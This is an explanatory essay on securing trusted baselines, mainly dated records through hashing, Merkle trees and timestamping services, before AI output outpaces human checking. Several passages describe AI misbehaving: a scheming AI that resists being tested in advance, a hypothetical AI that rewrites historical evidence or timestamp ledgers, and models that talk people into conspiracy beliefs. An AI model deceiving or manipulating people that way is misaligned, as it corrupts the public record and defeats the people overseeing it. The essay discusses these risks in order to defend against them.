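# Reference points to secure before AI outstrips human checking

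## What a trusted baseline is and how AI can take its value away

Low-background steel is steel made before the first nuclear explosion in July 1945. Steelmaking uses a lot of air, and once countries began testing bombs in the atmosphere, that air carried radioactive dust that could leave traces in the metal. These traces don't matter in a bridge or a car, but radiation from shielding interferes with a detector that looks for a few radioactive atoms inside a person's body, so the people who built such detectors looked for old metal. *A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements* (Lynch, 2007) describes counting rooms at many US Department of Energy sites with shields made of steel from before the Second World War. *Is pre-nuclear steel behind WWII ship targeting?* (Jones, Berry and Richardson) describes a British counter from 1963, for checking whether nuclear workers have taken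 in radioactive material, that contains almost 40 tons of steel from the battleship HMS Vanguard.

Most users no longer need pre-nuclear steel. The average person's yearly radiation dose from bomb tests fell from a peak of 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 to 0.005 by the time of UNSCEAR's *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2010), a report from the United Nations committee on atomic radiation. Natural sources add 2.4 millisieverts a year. Jones and colleagues found no evidence that anyone has put pre-nuclear steel into a whole-body counter since 2000. Physicists working on a dark matter experiment in Italy measured several commercial steels and picked the cleanest, and a neutrino experiment in China had its steel made to order. Jones and colleagues also doubt that weapons tests are the main cause of radioactivity in steel. They could find no measurement of it that anyone had traced to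 the tests, and they think the most common cause is medical and other radioactive sources that get into scrap by accident.

People wanted battleship plate partly because it was thick and already in large pieces. Its history was also easier to trace than that of newer metal, as Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* points out. A plate of unknown origin is much less useful, and one that goes through an ordinary recycling plant mixes with other scrap and loses its advantage. Age alone was not enough, so somebody had to know where the metal came from and keep it apart from other scrap.

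Soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people began to compare older web text to this steel, and a catalogue of such text, lowbackgroundsteel.ai, takes its name from it. Both are examples of a trusted baseline, meaning a reference fixed at a known time, against which people can compare later claims, texts, models or people. AI bears on five kinds:

- dated records, such as an archived news page or a contract, which show what existed by a certain day
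- human-written text from before language models (the programs behind chatbots) came into wide use
- evaluation sets, the collections of questions that researchers use to measure how good an AI model is
- human performance and judgment, meaning how well people do a task without AI and what they make of the results
- devices that issue a signed report on their own hardware and software, a practice called attestation

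### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three cryptographic tools come up again and again in attempts to secure these baselines.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 256 bits whether the input is one byte or many gigabytes, and flipping a single bit gives a radically different result, according to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" is a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes exactly one bit, and the string then begins 185f8db3. According to NIST's *hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs that produce the same one. These properties let a librarian who copies 64 characters into a notebook today check in ten years whether a huge file is still intact.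 A mismatch does not show how much has changed, because saving a photo with slightly stronger compression alters its hash as completely as painting a person out of it.

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Here is a toy version of RSA, one of the standard schemes. The public key is the pair (33, 3) and the secret key is 7. To sign the number 4, the owner calculates $4^7 = 16{,}384$, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can now check the signature: $16^3 = 4{,}096$, which leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 33, as it should. If a forger swaps the 4 for a 5, the check fails. In practice people sign a file's hash, and they use a number hundreds of digits long in place of 33, because anyone who can split that number into its prime factors (here 3 and 11) can work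 out the secret key. A valid signature shows that the key's holder vouched for the file. It does not show that the contents are true, and a signed statement that a photo dates from 2023 is worth only as much as the signer's word. (Timestamps, which prove that a file existed by a certain date, remove that dependence.)

A commitment is a published hash of a secret, which lets a person reveal the secret later and show that it has not changed. Suppose a forecaster wants to prove in December that she called an election correctly in June, without telling anyone her prediction in June. She writes "Party A wins" followed by a long random number, and publishes the hash of that line. In December she shows the line, and anyone can recompute the hash. Without the random number, a curious reader could hash "Party A wins" and "Party B wins" in June and see which one matched. She could still cheat by publishing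 a commitment for each party and revealing only the one that came true, so her readers need to know how many she made. The same goes for an examiner who commits to a set of test questions before a new AI model comes out.

### Four ways a baseline loses its value

Forgery can become easy. *Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a recent time when photos were so hard to fake that they counted as proof. Easy forgery also makes genuine photos weaker evidence, since a person caught in one can plausibly call it a fake.

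AI output can get into data that people assume is human, even when nobody intends to deceive. Researchers call this contamination, a term they also use when test questions get into a model's training data. To avoid it, some now exclude data from recent years. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses only data from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), which also compares human and machine text, takes its Reddit posts only from before 2018. There is no agreed cutoff date. Both choices are defensible because ChatGPT made machine text common, but models could already write a passable paragraph some years earlier.

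The people or conditions being measured can disappear. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) uses data analysis reports that introductory statistics students wrote from 2021 to 2025, alongside text from four language models. The early reports show how students wrote before ChatGPT, and the comparison is possible only because those reports still exist. A teacher who started collecting today could not get writing from students who had never had access to a chatbot.

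Finally, the checker can become unable to judge what it checks. For example, when a panel of experts scores research plans, its scores are meaningful as long as the panel can tell a good plan from a bad one that looks good. If AI systems start to submit plans that the panel cannot follow, the scores lose their meaning, even though the panel is as competent as before.

### What it means for AI to outstrip human checking

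Verification means establishing that a claim or output is correct without relying on the word of whoever produced it. AI outstrips human verification in a field when it produces work there that people cannot check, or cannot check at a price they are willing to pay. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this into a condition. People can safely automate a task if

$$c_A < w \quad \text{and} \quad c_H < B,$$

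where $c_A$ is the cost of having AI do the task, $w$ is the human wage, $c_H$ is the cost for people to verify the result and $B$ is the most that the user will spend on verification. If the first inequality holds and the second fails, the AI is cheap enough to use but too expensive to check, and competition pushes firms to use it anyway. The condition does not require anyone to understand how the AI works. It only requires that they can check what comes out.

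This happens domain by domain, because some tasks are much harder to check than others. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives some examples of easy checks: a programmer can run a piece of code, a reader can click a link to see whether it exists, and a mathematician can give a proof to Lean, a program that checks every step. In these cases, AI can be far better than any person at producing the work without outstripping people's ability to check it. A mathematician does not have to follow a thousand-page proof if Lean accepts it.

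She still has to check that the formal statement at the top is the theorem she meant, just as a programmer has to ask whether the tests cover the cases that matter, because a mechanical check covers only what somebody wrote down. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a related argument about human effort. In its model, people can leave routine bug fixes almost entirely to an AI agent because tests catch the mistakes. For a new algorithm with a test suite, the agent can correct itself, but human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task because someone has to specify what is new in it. Standard reports need little specification, but a person must review them. Frontier research is the worst case because people have to both specify the work and check it.

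Where there is no mechanical check, people fall back on expert judgment, and often the expert can only be sure after a long wait. Catalini and colleagues cite thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. They write the cost of checking as

$$c_H = w(S) \cdot \frac{t}{S},$$

where $t$ is how long it takes for the world to show whether the work was right, $S$ is the stock of human experience and $w(S)$ is what experienced people charge. A company strategy may take years to fail, so $t$ is large and checking is expensive. If wages rise faster than experience does, the best experts also cost more per check. The authors further argue that checking will get harder because AI is taking over the junior work through which people become experts. That sits awkwardly with their own formula: if wages rise faster than experience, then a smaller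 $S$ makes checking cheaper. The argument works if experts' wages hold up while experience shrinks, which seems plausible when experts are scarce, but it is an extra assumption. All of this is theory, and it does not tell us how far any real field is from the point where checking fails.

There is some reason to expect AI to outstrip human checking first in fields where machines can check the work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), argued that the best predictor of what AI will do well is whether it can practice, which means starting over, making many attempts and getting an automatic score for each. If he is right, machines can do the checking where AI improves fastest, which is mildly reassuring, though less so if skill at proofs and code carries over to work that nobody can score.

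Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents of all kinds will come with a checklist from several language models, covering qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, much as mathematicians already use Lean and programmers use tests. Catalini and colleagues expect this to create false confidence, since a checker that shares blind spots with the system it checks will miss the same errors. Who is right depends on how independent the checkers are. A language model might rate an essay higher because it sounds persuasive, whereas Lean's result doesn't depend on how a proof sounds. Checking is hardest when the producer wants bad work to pass. A buyer who needs a working program can reject anything confusing and ask for another, but an inspector who must rule on whatever a clever opponent submits cannot.

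"Hard to verify" is a loose category. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other hard ones. The difference matters for baselines because money can pay for an expensive check but not for a judgment that no living expert can make.

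### What people can remake later and what they must record in time

Some baselines can be secured later. Anyone can run an old proof through a checker decades from now. An examiner can write new questions at any time, as long as someone can still establish the right answers. Steel turned out to be one of these baselines too, although it may not have seemed so in 1963. Fallout declined, and physicists learned to measure new metal well enough that they no longer needed to rely on the metal's age.

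Other baselines exist only if someone records them in time. The clearest example is the date of a file. *Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure* explains, in its writer's comments under the post, that a timestamp has to be made at the time it is for, whereas people can decide later which slightly different versions of a file count as the same. Nobody can make a 2026 timestamp in 2030, however much they spend. Similarly, if nobody measured how well people did a job before they had AI to help, nobody can recover that baseline later.

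Human writing falls somewhere in between. A researcher can still put volunteers in a room with pens and paper and get text that no machine wrote. But those volunteers may have spent years reading AI prose, and some will have learned to write with AI's help, so their essays would be a good baseline for how people write now but a doubtful one for 2021. Fallout faded as the radioactive dust settled and decayed, but the researcher can't expect this problem to fade the same way, because machine-written text stays online until someone deletes it.

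## The case for acting early and the case for waiting

Waiting worked for steel. The argument for treating other baselines differently has four premises:

1. People will need the baseline.
2. They cannot recreate it later.
3. Later AI cannot replace it.
4. Securing it now is cheap.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, gives a general reason to believe the first premise. People trust a claim because it looks convincing, which makes sense only as long as convincing claims tend to be true. Generative AI makes it very easy to produce convincing claims, true or not, so readers need something else to go on. The premise is safer for things nobody can observe any more, such as what happened at a town meeting in 2009, than for things people can still check. Danjou could still confirm that Coldplay is a real band by going to a concert, so he overstates the problem in his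 blog post *The Pre-AI Timestamp* when he writes, using his own memory as an example, that he knows this only because they existed before AI did.

The weight falls on a different premise for different baselines, because some premises are nearly certain and others are wide open.

| Baseline | Premise that carries the weight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Dated records | 3 (later AI cannot replace it) | A timestamp is cheap and nobody can make it later, but other evidence might settle the same disputes. |
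| Human-written text | 2 (people cannot recreate it) | Volunteers can still write without AI, though perhaps not as they would have in 2021. |
| Evaluation sets | 2 (people cannot recreate it) | Examiners can write new questions for as long as someone can establish the answers. |
| Human performance and judgment | 4 (securing it is cheap) | Nobody can go back and measure people before they had AI, but measuring them now means paying for their time. |
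| Devices that attest | 4 (securing it is cheap) | Someone has to design, build and install the hardware. |

### A rule for deciding

The four premises fit into one inequality. Act now if

$$p \times V \times (1 - s) > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that people both need the baseline and lose it through delay, $V$ is what it would be worth to them, $s$ is the share of that value that later substitutes could supply, and $C$ is the cost of acting now.

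Take a regional newspaper that has already scanned its back issues and could hash and timestamp the scans for $20,000. Suppose the archive would be worth $5 million in the disputes where it mattered, there is a 2% chance that such disputes arise and that delay has ruined the archive as evidence by then, and later substitutes could do half the job. (All these numbers are illustrative.) Then

$$0.02 \times \$5{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.5) = \$50{,}000,$$

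and the newspaper should act. If substitutes could do 90% of the job, the left side falls to $10,000 and the newspaper should keep its money. The answer flips at $s = 0.8$.

People can easily misuse the rule by counting the same good news twice. Someone who expects excellent AI historians may lower $p$, because few people will then need the archive, and also raise $s$, because the AI historians can replace it. But $s$ should describe only the cases where people need the archive, and those are disproportionately cases where AI historians turned out badly or nobody trusts them, so $s$ is lower than it first appears.

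$C$ should also be the extra cost of acting now instead of later. One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* illustrates the value of waiting with a trip to Barnard's Star, which would take 12,000 years with today's rockets and less than fifty with a fusion drive that people might build later. If travelers left today, people who set out later could overtake their descendants. A reader points out in the comments that travelers in deep space can't swap engines, whereas a project on Earth can adopt a new AI model as soon as it comes out. An archivist can likewise hash the files this week and leave the cataloging until better software is available.

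### Which problems can people leave to later AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) present the general argument for waiting in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, then argue against it. On this view, a superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) will take over if its goals conflict with human interests, and no other preparation will matter. If it does what people want, they can ask it to solve their other problems. The only problem to work on now would therefore be its goals.

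They accept this reasoning for some work. For example, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand makes a difference only until AI can do it much better. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's notes on the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom similarly argues that many questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait for people or machines better equipped to answer them, but questions about AI safety cannot.

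MacAskill and Moorhouse would focus preparation on three things:

- "Challenges that arise before we have superintelligence that can help us" solve them
- challenges where "windows of opportunity to solve the challenge will close" before we have such help
- "Ensuring that we get helpful superintelligence earlier in time", that key decision-makers can and do use it, and that as many people as possible have access to it without adding to other catastrophic risks

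Dated records meet the second condition more literally than most of the paper's examples, which include norms on autonomous weapons and agreements about outer space. A timestamp added late can't prove that a record existed earlier, whereas a late treaty may still do some good. Measurements of people who have not yet started to use AI also meet the condition, but most test questions don't.

The first condition probably holds for records as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI may well be able to disrupt society's collective reasoning before we can use AI to manage the disruption, and convincing fakes already exist, while no AI yet exists that a court would let rule on them. Records also have some connection to the third condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could come to trust an AI by training it on data up to 2015, having it forecast 2016, and repeating this for later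 years, although they warn that the method could be difficult. It needs reliable dates, because a 2017 article filed under 2015 could reveal what happened in 2016.

Meeting these conditions shows only that waiting means losing something, and that loss may not matter. Most of what people say and do every day is lost, and hardly anyone misses it.

Greg Colbourn made a broader criticism when Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) announced their paper on a forum. He objected that the paper assumes people can control superintelligence at all. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, and wants all effort to go into preventing that. Moorhouse replied that this view lowers the value of work on other problems, but by less than one might think. Someone who expects a takeover with 60% probability should value such work 40/99, or about 0.4, times as highly as someone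 who puts it at 1%. The same discount applies to the newspaper. If the 2% figure is conditional on people staying in charge, a 60% chance of takeover cuts the expected benefit from $50,000 to $20,000, which equals the cost, and Colbourn's 90% cuts it to $5,000. A small investment can therefore be worthwhile for someone fairly pessimistic, but not for someone as pessimistic as Colbourn.

### Better detectors, spare copies and the wrong choices

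The most optimistic reason to wait is that better AI may detect forgeries and reconstruct the past. Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last* describes how AI can already find relevant files in a large archive that a keyword search would miss. AI can also extract text from scans and old video. A forger who invents a memo has to make it fit the weather that day, the train timetable and everyone else's letters, and AI makes it much easier to check all of these. For a well-documented event, $s$ could be very high.

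It is much lower where little else survives. If a forger sets a file's date to 2009 and gets every other detail right, even a very intelligent AI will find nothing in the file to expose the forgery. AI also can't read records that have rotted. People would also need a reason to believe the AI's verdict. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats handing decisions to AI as one of the main strategies for managing AI risk, provided the AIs are not scheming against us. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to a book about superintelligence, argues that nobody can fully test that condition in advance, because an AI that has no real chance to seize power is in a different situation from one that does.

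That worry is overblown for a narrow program that only dates documents, because its makers can test it on documents they know to be real or fake. But they need some documents whose age is certain, so somebody must have kept a dated sample.

An opinion piece in Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, draws the opposite conclusion from the weakness of detectors. It argues that nobody can reliably detect AI-written text any more, that the same will be true of photos within 24 months, and that any archive not secured by then will stay unverifiable forever. The last claim is too strong, because historians authenticated documents long before detectors or hashes existed, by examining the paper, who had kept it and what other sources mentioned. An unsecured archive would lose some of its value as evidence, and how much depends on what else survives.

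Another reason to wait is that public records already exist in many independent copies, which makes them hard to rewrite. To change a famous newspaper's front page from 2001, a forger would have to alter copies in libraries, private collections and hard drives in dozens of countries. *timestamping through the Singularity*, one of several forum proposals to timestamp public archives, describes a hypothetical AI that could do this by altering every piece of physical evidence down to the microscopic level. A commenter replies that such an AI could also rewrite the public ledger that holds the timestamps. Another answers that a false history would still need as much computation behind it as the real one, as long as nobody has broken the hashes. But an AI that controlled all the matter on Earth probably wouldn't need to match that computation.

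Spare copies are a good defense for famous records, but obscure ones often have too few copies for this to work well. A village newspaper may survive as one bound volume and one scan. Copies also do little against a forger who invents a record instead of altering one, such as a "newly discovered" memo that no library ever held. Timestamps help against such forgeries only if most genuine records of that kind have them, so that a missing timestamp is suspicious.

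Partial coverage may even do harm. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a NIST finding that people distrust authentic content more when its provenance label is incomplete or falsified than when it has no label. An archive without timestamps differs somewhat from content with a broken label, but people could still distrust a genuine record because it lacks the proofs that the records around it have.

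The last reason to wait is that early choices may preserve the wrong things. A 2014 essay from the Global Priorities Project calls this problem nearsightedness, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. It estimates that specific research done decades too early could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. The essay also lists reasons to start early, such as a job whose stages must be done in order. It says nearsightedness is least of a problem for general-purpose resources, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter.

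For dated records, this suggests covering as much as possible instead of trying to pick what will matter. Hashing makes that feasible because hashes are small. *AI is Coming for the Past, too* adds that nobody has to publish the timestamped documents for them to serve their purpose, which avoids many copyright problems. But a hash is useless if the file disappears, and storing files costs more than hashing them, so somebody still has to choose what to keep. The objection is stronger for human performance, where there is no affordable way to measure everything. A researcher who set out in 2016 to record what people could do without AI might have tested translators and never thought of programmers.

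### An AI that can persuade people need not forge anything

A commenter under *timestamping through the Singularity* asks readers to imagine opening a securely timestamped archive in the future and finding that its scientific papers and ordinary books are full of pink unicorns, described as real animals that people see and film. The commenter expects that readers would dismiss the archive as an elaborate hoax rather than relearn history. If so, an AI trying to falsify history would find it easier to persuade people to distrust the archive than to tamper with it.

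Some evidence suggests that AI can talk people into false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first, a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version raised and lowered belief by about as much.

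Two other results give more hope. When the researchers told people that the model had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. When they instructed the model to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote the theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. This suggests that much of the model's power to promote the theories came from false claims, which a trusted record can expose. The instruction may also have made the model argue less forcefully, which would explain part of the drop. But the researchers admitted the deception and had it corrected right after the conversation, which a real propagandist would not do.

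An AI that has been right for years might be harder to resist. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record did not increase advisers' persuasiveness overall, but in one comparison it raised the success rate of AI advisers from 74% to 90%, and that of human advisers only from 50% to 51%. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that skilled AI persuasion could instead make people resist all arguments, including good ones. If that happened, a true archive would convince fewer people.

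The objection shows that a secure archive is not enough to keep a society's beliefs about the past accurate, but it is a much weaker argument against the archive's usefulness to people who are willing to check. The unicorn example is also unusually hard, because the archive contradicts everything its readers remember. Most disputes are about things people have no memory of, such as whether a minister signed a certain letter, so readers have much less reason to doubt a dated copy.

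In the rule, persuasion lowers $V$ by an amount that depends on who has to believe the record. The loss could be large for evidence of an atrocity, because much of its value comes from convincing the public. The loss is small for a land registry, because only a judge and a few officials have to accept an entry.

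## How a timestamp proves that a record is old

Suppose that judge has to decide whether a digital land registry entry really dates from 2009. The date on the file doesn't help, because anyone can set a computer's clock to 2009. Dating a record was easier on paper. An inventor could show when she had an idea by writing it in a sewn notebook with numbered pages, leaving no page blank, and having a notary stamp the book now and then. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) pointed out that such methods need a material that shows signs of tampering and a witness whom people trust. A digital file can be altered without showing it. They set out to date the data itself, so that even a corrupt witness could not give a file the wrong date.

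### How linking stops a dishonest service

The simplest design is a company that receives a copy of the file, notes the time and keeps the copy in case of a dispute. Haber and Stornetta point out that the company can read the file, that long files are expensive to send and store, and that the company might lose its copy or write down the wrong time. Two changes fix these problems. The customer sends only a hash of the file, and the company adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The customer can check it right away, and the company doesn't need to keep anything.

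But a company that takes bribes can sign a false date as easily as a true one. Haber and Stornetta's solution is to make every certificate depend on the ones before it. For the $n$th request, the company signs

$$C_n = (n,\ t_n,\ \mathrm{id}_n,\ y_n,\ L_n),$$

where $t_n$ is the time, $\mathrm{id}_n$ is the customer's number, $y_n$ is the hash of the customer's file and $L_n$ is linking information from the previous request:

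$$L_n = (t_{n-1},\ \mathrm{id}_{n-1},\ y_{n-1},\ H(L_{n-1})).$$

$H$ is a hash function. Because $L_n$ includes a hash of $L_{n-1}$, which includes a hash of $L_{n-2}$, and so on, every certificate depends on every earlier request. When the next request comes in, the company also gives the previous customer the identity of the new requester.

Suppose Alice makes request 500, Bob 501 and Carol 502. Anyone who doubts Alice's date can ask Bob for his certificate, which contains Alice's hash and the time of her request. If Bob may have helped fake the date, the doubter can ask Carol, whose certificate contains a hash of Bob's linking information, and then continue with later requesters in the same way.

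Suppose that months later Dave bribes the company to give a forged deed Alice's place in the sequence. Bob's certificate would have to contain Dave's hash, but Bob already has his certificate, and it contains Alice's. The company would need two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly find. It can't issue certificates for future dates either, because they would have to contain hashes that other customers haven't sent yet. The only remaining fraud is to invent a series of customers and certificates long enough that the person checking gives up.

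The scheme relies on customers to keep their certificates and answer questions about them years later. Haber and Stornetta suggest linking each request to the next several customers, so that any one of them can confirm it. They also propose a design without a company, which uses the file's hash to select $k$ other users at random as witnesses, all of whom have to sign the hash and the time. A forger would have to keep altering the file until its hash selected only accomplices. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of users will cooperate with the forger, this takes $\varepsilon^{-k}$ tries on average. With half of all users corrupt and 80 witnesses, that is $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$ tries. Haber and Stornetta say the number of witnesses stays manageable even if 90% of users are corrupt, but the same level of security would then take more than 500 witnesses, all of whom would have to respond to every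 request.

### One line in a newspaper for a million files

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) replaces the search for Bob and Carol with a check against a newspaper. The service prints a hash there that depends on all of the day's requests, and many libraries keep copies of the newspaper on microfilm. A forged series of certificates is worthless unless it leads to the printed hash.

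No newspaper would print a million hashes a day, so the service first combines them in a Merkle tree, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used to certify a directory of public keys. For four files with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the service calculates

$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}),$$

and prints only the root. The owner of file 3 keeps the file, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. Years later, anyone can hash file 3, combine the result with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combine that with $h_{12}$, and compare the outcome with the newspaper. If someone has changed a single letter of the file, every hash on the way up comes out different.

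The owner never needs to see the other files, and doubling the number of files adds only one hash to each proof. A proof for one file among $N$ therefore contains about $\log_2 N$ hashes, which is 2 for four files and 20 for a million. Bayer and colleagues compare the method to a tournament in which newspapers report only the winner, but any player who remembers a short list of opponents can prove that she took part.

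### Signed tokens, newspapers and Bitcoin

People now use at least three kinds of timestamp, and only two of them remove the need to trust the timestamping service, as Haber and Stornetta proposed.

The exception is the signed token. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard. A timestamping authority receives a hash, adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result with a key that it uses for nothing else. This is fast, and the time can be precise to a fraction of a second. However, the tokens are not linked to one another, so their reliability depends on the authority being honest and keeping its key secure. If a thief gets the key, nobody can trust any token signed with it, even those from years before the theft, because the thief can write any date on a new one. Adams and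 colleagues suggest that the authority keep a log of all its tokens, or that users get tokens from two authorities. Even an orderly retirement of a key can invalidate its tokens, because under the standard, users must treat every token from a key as invalid if the authority withdraws the key's certificate without recording a reason.

The company Surety has sold linked timestamps since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts, a blog about distributed computing. At regular intervals, Surety builds a Merkle tree of new requests, hashes the root together with the previous interval's hash, and publishes the result in The New York Times. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* explains that a customer can check a timestamp without the company's help, using only the timestamp and the newspaper, which the Library of Congress keeps. An intruder who replaces a file on a website can also replace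 the hash next to it, so the fake matches when a visitor checks it. Letters Blogatory, a law blog, points out that changing a newspaper in every library is much harder, although this helps only people who go to the library to check. Decentralized Thoughts notes that users also have to trust Surety to accept everyone's requests, and the newspaper to last and to show everyone the same hash.

Bitcoin can replace the newspaper. Its ledger, the blockchain, is a series of blocks, each containing the hash of the one before it. To add a block, computers called miners search by brute force for a number that makes the block's hash start with many zeros. Anyone who wants to alter an old block has to redo this search for that block and all later ones, while the other miners keep adding new blocks. In 2017, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, redoing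 one day's blocks would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in energy, even without competition from other miners.

Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, released the timestamping system OpenTimestamps in 2016. Its servers collect hashes from users, combine them in Merkle trees and put the root in a Bitcoin transaction. One transaction can cover any number of files, so users pay nothing. They get a provisional receipt in about a second and can download the full proof a few hours later. In an example included with the software, the proof for a file containing "Hello World!" uses 11 hashes to link a Bitcoin transaction to a block from May 28, 2015. Todd estimates that the time on a block is very likely right to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. According to a talk at SFSCON (2025), a free software conference in Italy, dozens of companies use OpenTimestamps.

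The OpenTimestamps servers can't fake a date, but if they go offline, a user who has only the provisional receipt has no proof. Something similar happened with OriginStamp, which used to combine each day's hashes into one Bitcoin transaction. Gwern explains in *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* that to check a file, a user had to find the full list of that day's hashes in OriginStamp's archives. The OriginStamp service Gwern used no longer exists. Users of any such service should download their complete proofs as soon as they can.

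| | Signed token (RFC 3161) | Newspaper (Surety) | Bitcoin (OpenTimestamps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people need to check it | The token, the authority's public key and a record of whether that key is still valid | The timestamp and an old newspaper | The proof and a copy of Bitcoin's ledger |
| Precision | A second or better | The day of publication, if Surety is gone | Hours, and almost certainly within a day |
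| How a forger could backdate a file | Steal the key or bribe the authority | Replace the newspaper in every library | Redo Bitcoin's mining from that date on |

An archive can timestamp the same root in all three ways at very little extra cost. A forger could then produce all three proofs for a new record only if all three methods failed.

### What a timestamp leaves open

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date. Like a signature, it doesn't show that the contents are true. It also doesn't show who made the file. RFC 3161 forbids the authority from naming the requester in the token, and someone who steals a manuscript can timestamp it before its author does.

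A timestamp also does not show that the file was the only version. Todd gives the example of a colleague who says one thing in a chat and, after the project fails a year later, claims to have said another. A log timestamped at the time of the chat is not conclusive, because its owner could have timestamped two conflicting logs. But a year earlier the owner probably had no idea that this remark would matter. Haber and Stornetta rely on the same point when they recommend that companies routinely timestamp all their documents, because by the time anyone knows which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them.

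Generative AI weakens this protection. A forger can produce ten thousand plausible memos today, put them all in one Merkle tree for free, and in 2035 reveal only the one that turns out to be useful. Haber and Stornetta also suggested timestamping a daily log of every document the company creates, which is a partial defense. A court that sees the whole log can notice ten thousand memos from one afternoon and tell if the company has destroyed any of the logged documents.

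### Proving that a record is not older than it looks

A timestamp gives the latest date on which a file could have been created, but sometimes people also need the earliest. Bayer and colleagues state the general principle that a document must have come after a certain moment if it includes something nobody could have predicted before then. Kidnappers photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper because nobody could have known the headlines the day before. For a digital file, the hash of the newest Bitcoin block works well, since even the miners don't know it until they find it. If a file contains the hash of a block from Monday and has a timestamp from Wednesday, someone finished it between Monday and Wednesday.

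This dates only the finished file, since someone could add Monday's hash to the bottom of an old letter. Haber and Stornetta say that the earliest date applies to the content only if making the record and timestamping it are a single step. They imagine a telephone exchange that needs linking information from the previous call to connect the next one, so each call has a fixed place in the sequence. A speaker in a video could read the newest hash aloud, but an editor with good AI could dub it onto older footage. The two dates limit how long a forger had. A ten-minute gap used to rule out almost any convincing fake video, but it rules out much less now that AI can make one in minutes.

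### The proposal to timestamp the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive is a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. US courts have accepted these copies as evidence of what a page contained at a given time. But *Trusted Timestamping of Mementos* (2017), a post from WS-DL, a research group that studies web archives, points out that the same archive supplies both the page and its date, which leaves some room for doubt.

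The proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would remove that doubt by timestamping all public content, beginning with the Archive. If AI gets better at making fakes faster than at spotting them, people may eventually have to doubt everything. The proposal's main argument is that a timestamp would still become more useful as detectors improve, however good forgery gets in the meantime. A file with a 2023 timestamp can be a fake only if somebody made it with the tools of 2023, but a person who examines it in 2040 can use the detectors of 2040.

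The argument is sound, but older timestamps are stronger evidence. Johnson (2021), in *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping*, describes timestamping his journal before AI could have written it. A journal begun and timestamped in 2026 benefits much less, since AI can already write a convincing one. For a record from before AI, such as a scan of a 1950 newspaper, a timestamp made today still rules out any later forgery, though not one that somebody slipped into the collection last year.

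The proposal estimates the cost from the number of items in the Archive, $7.8 \times 10^{11}$, and the size of a SHA-256 hash, 32 bytes:

$$7.8 \times 10^{11} \times 32 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes} = 25 \text{ TB}.$$

A Merkle tree has about as many hashes above the bottom row as in it, so storing the whole tree takes about 50 TB. Since $\log_2(7.8 \times 10^{11}) \approx 39.5$, each proof needs 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. At the disk prices in the proposal, $7.50 to $14.50 per terabyte, 50 TB costs $375 to $725. The proposal's budget, which also covers spare copies, labor and continuous updates, is five digits a year.

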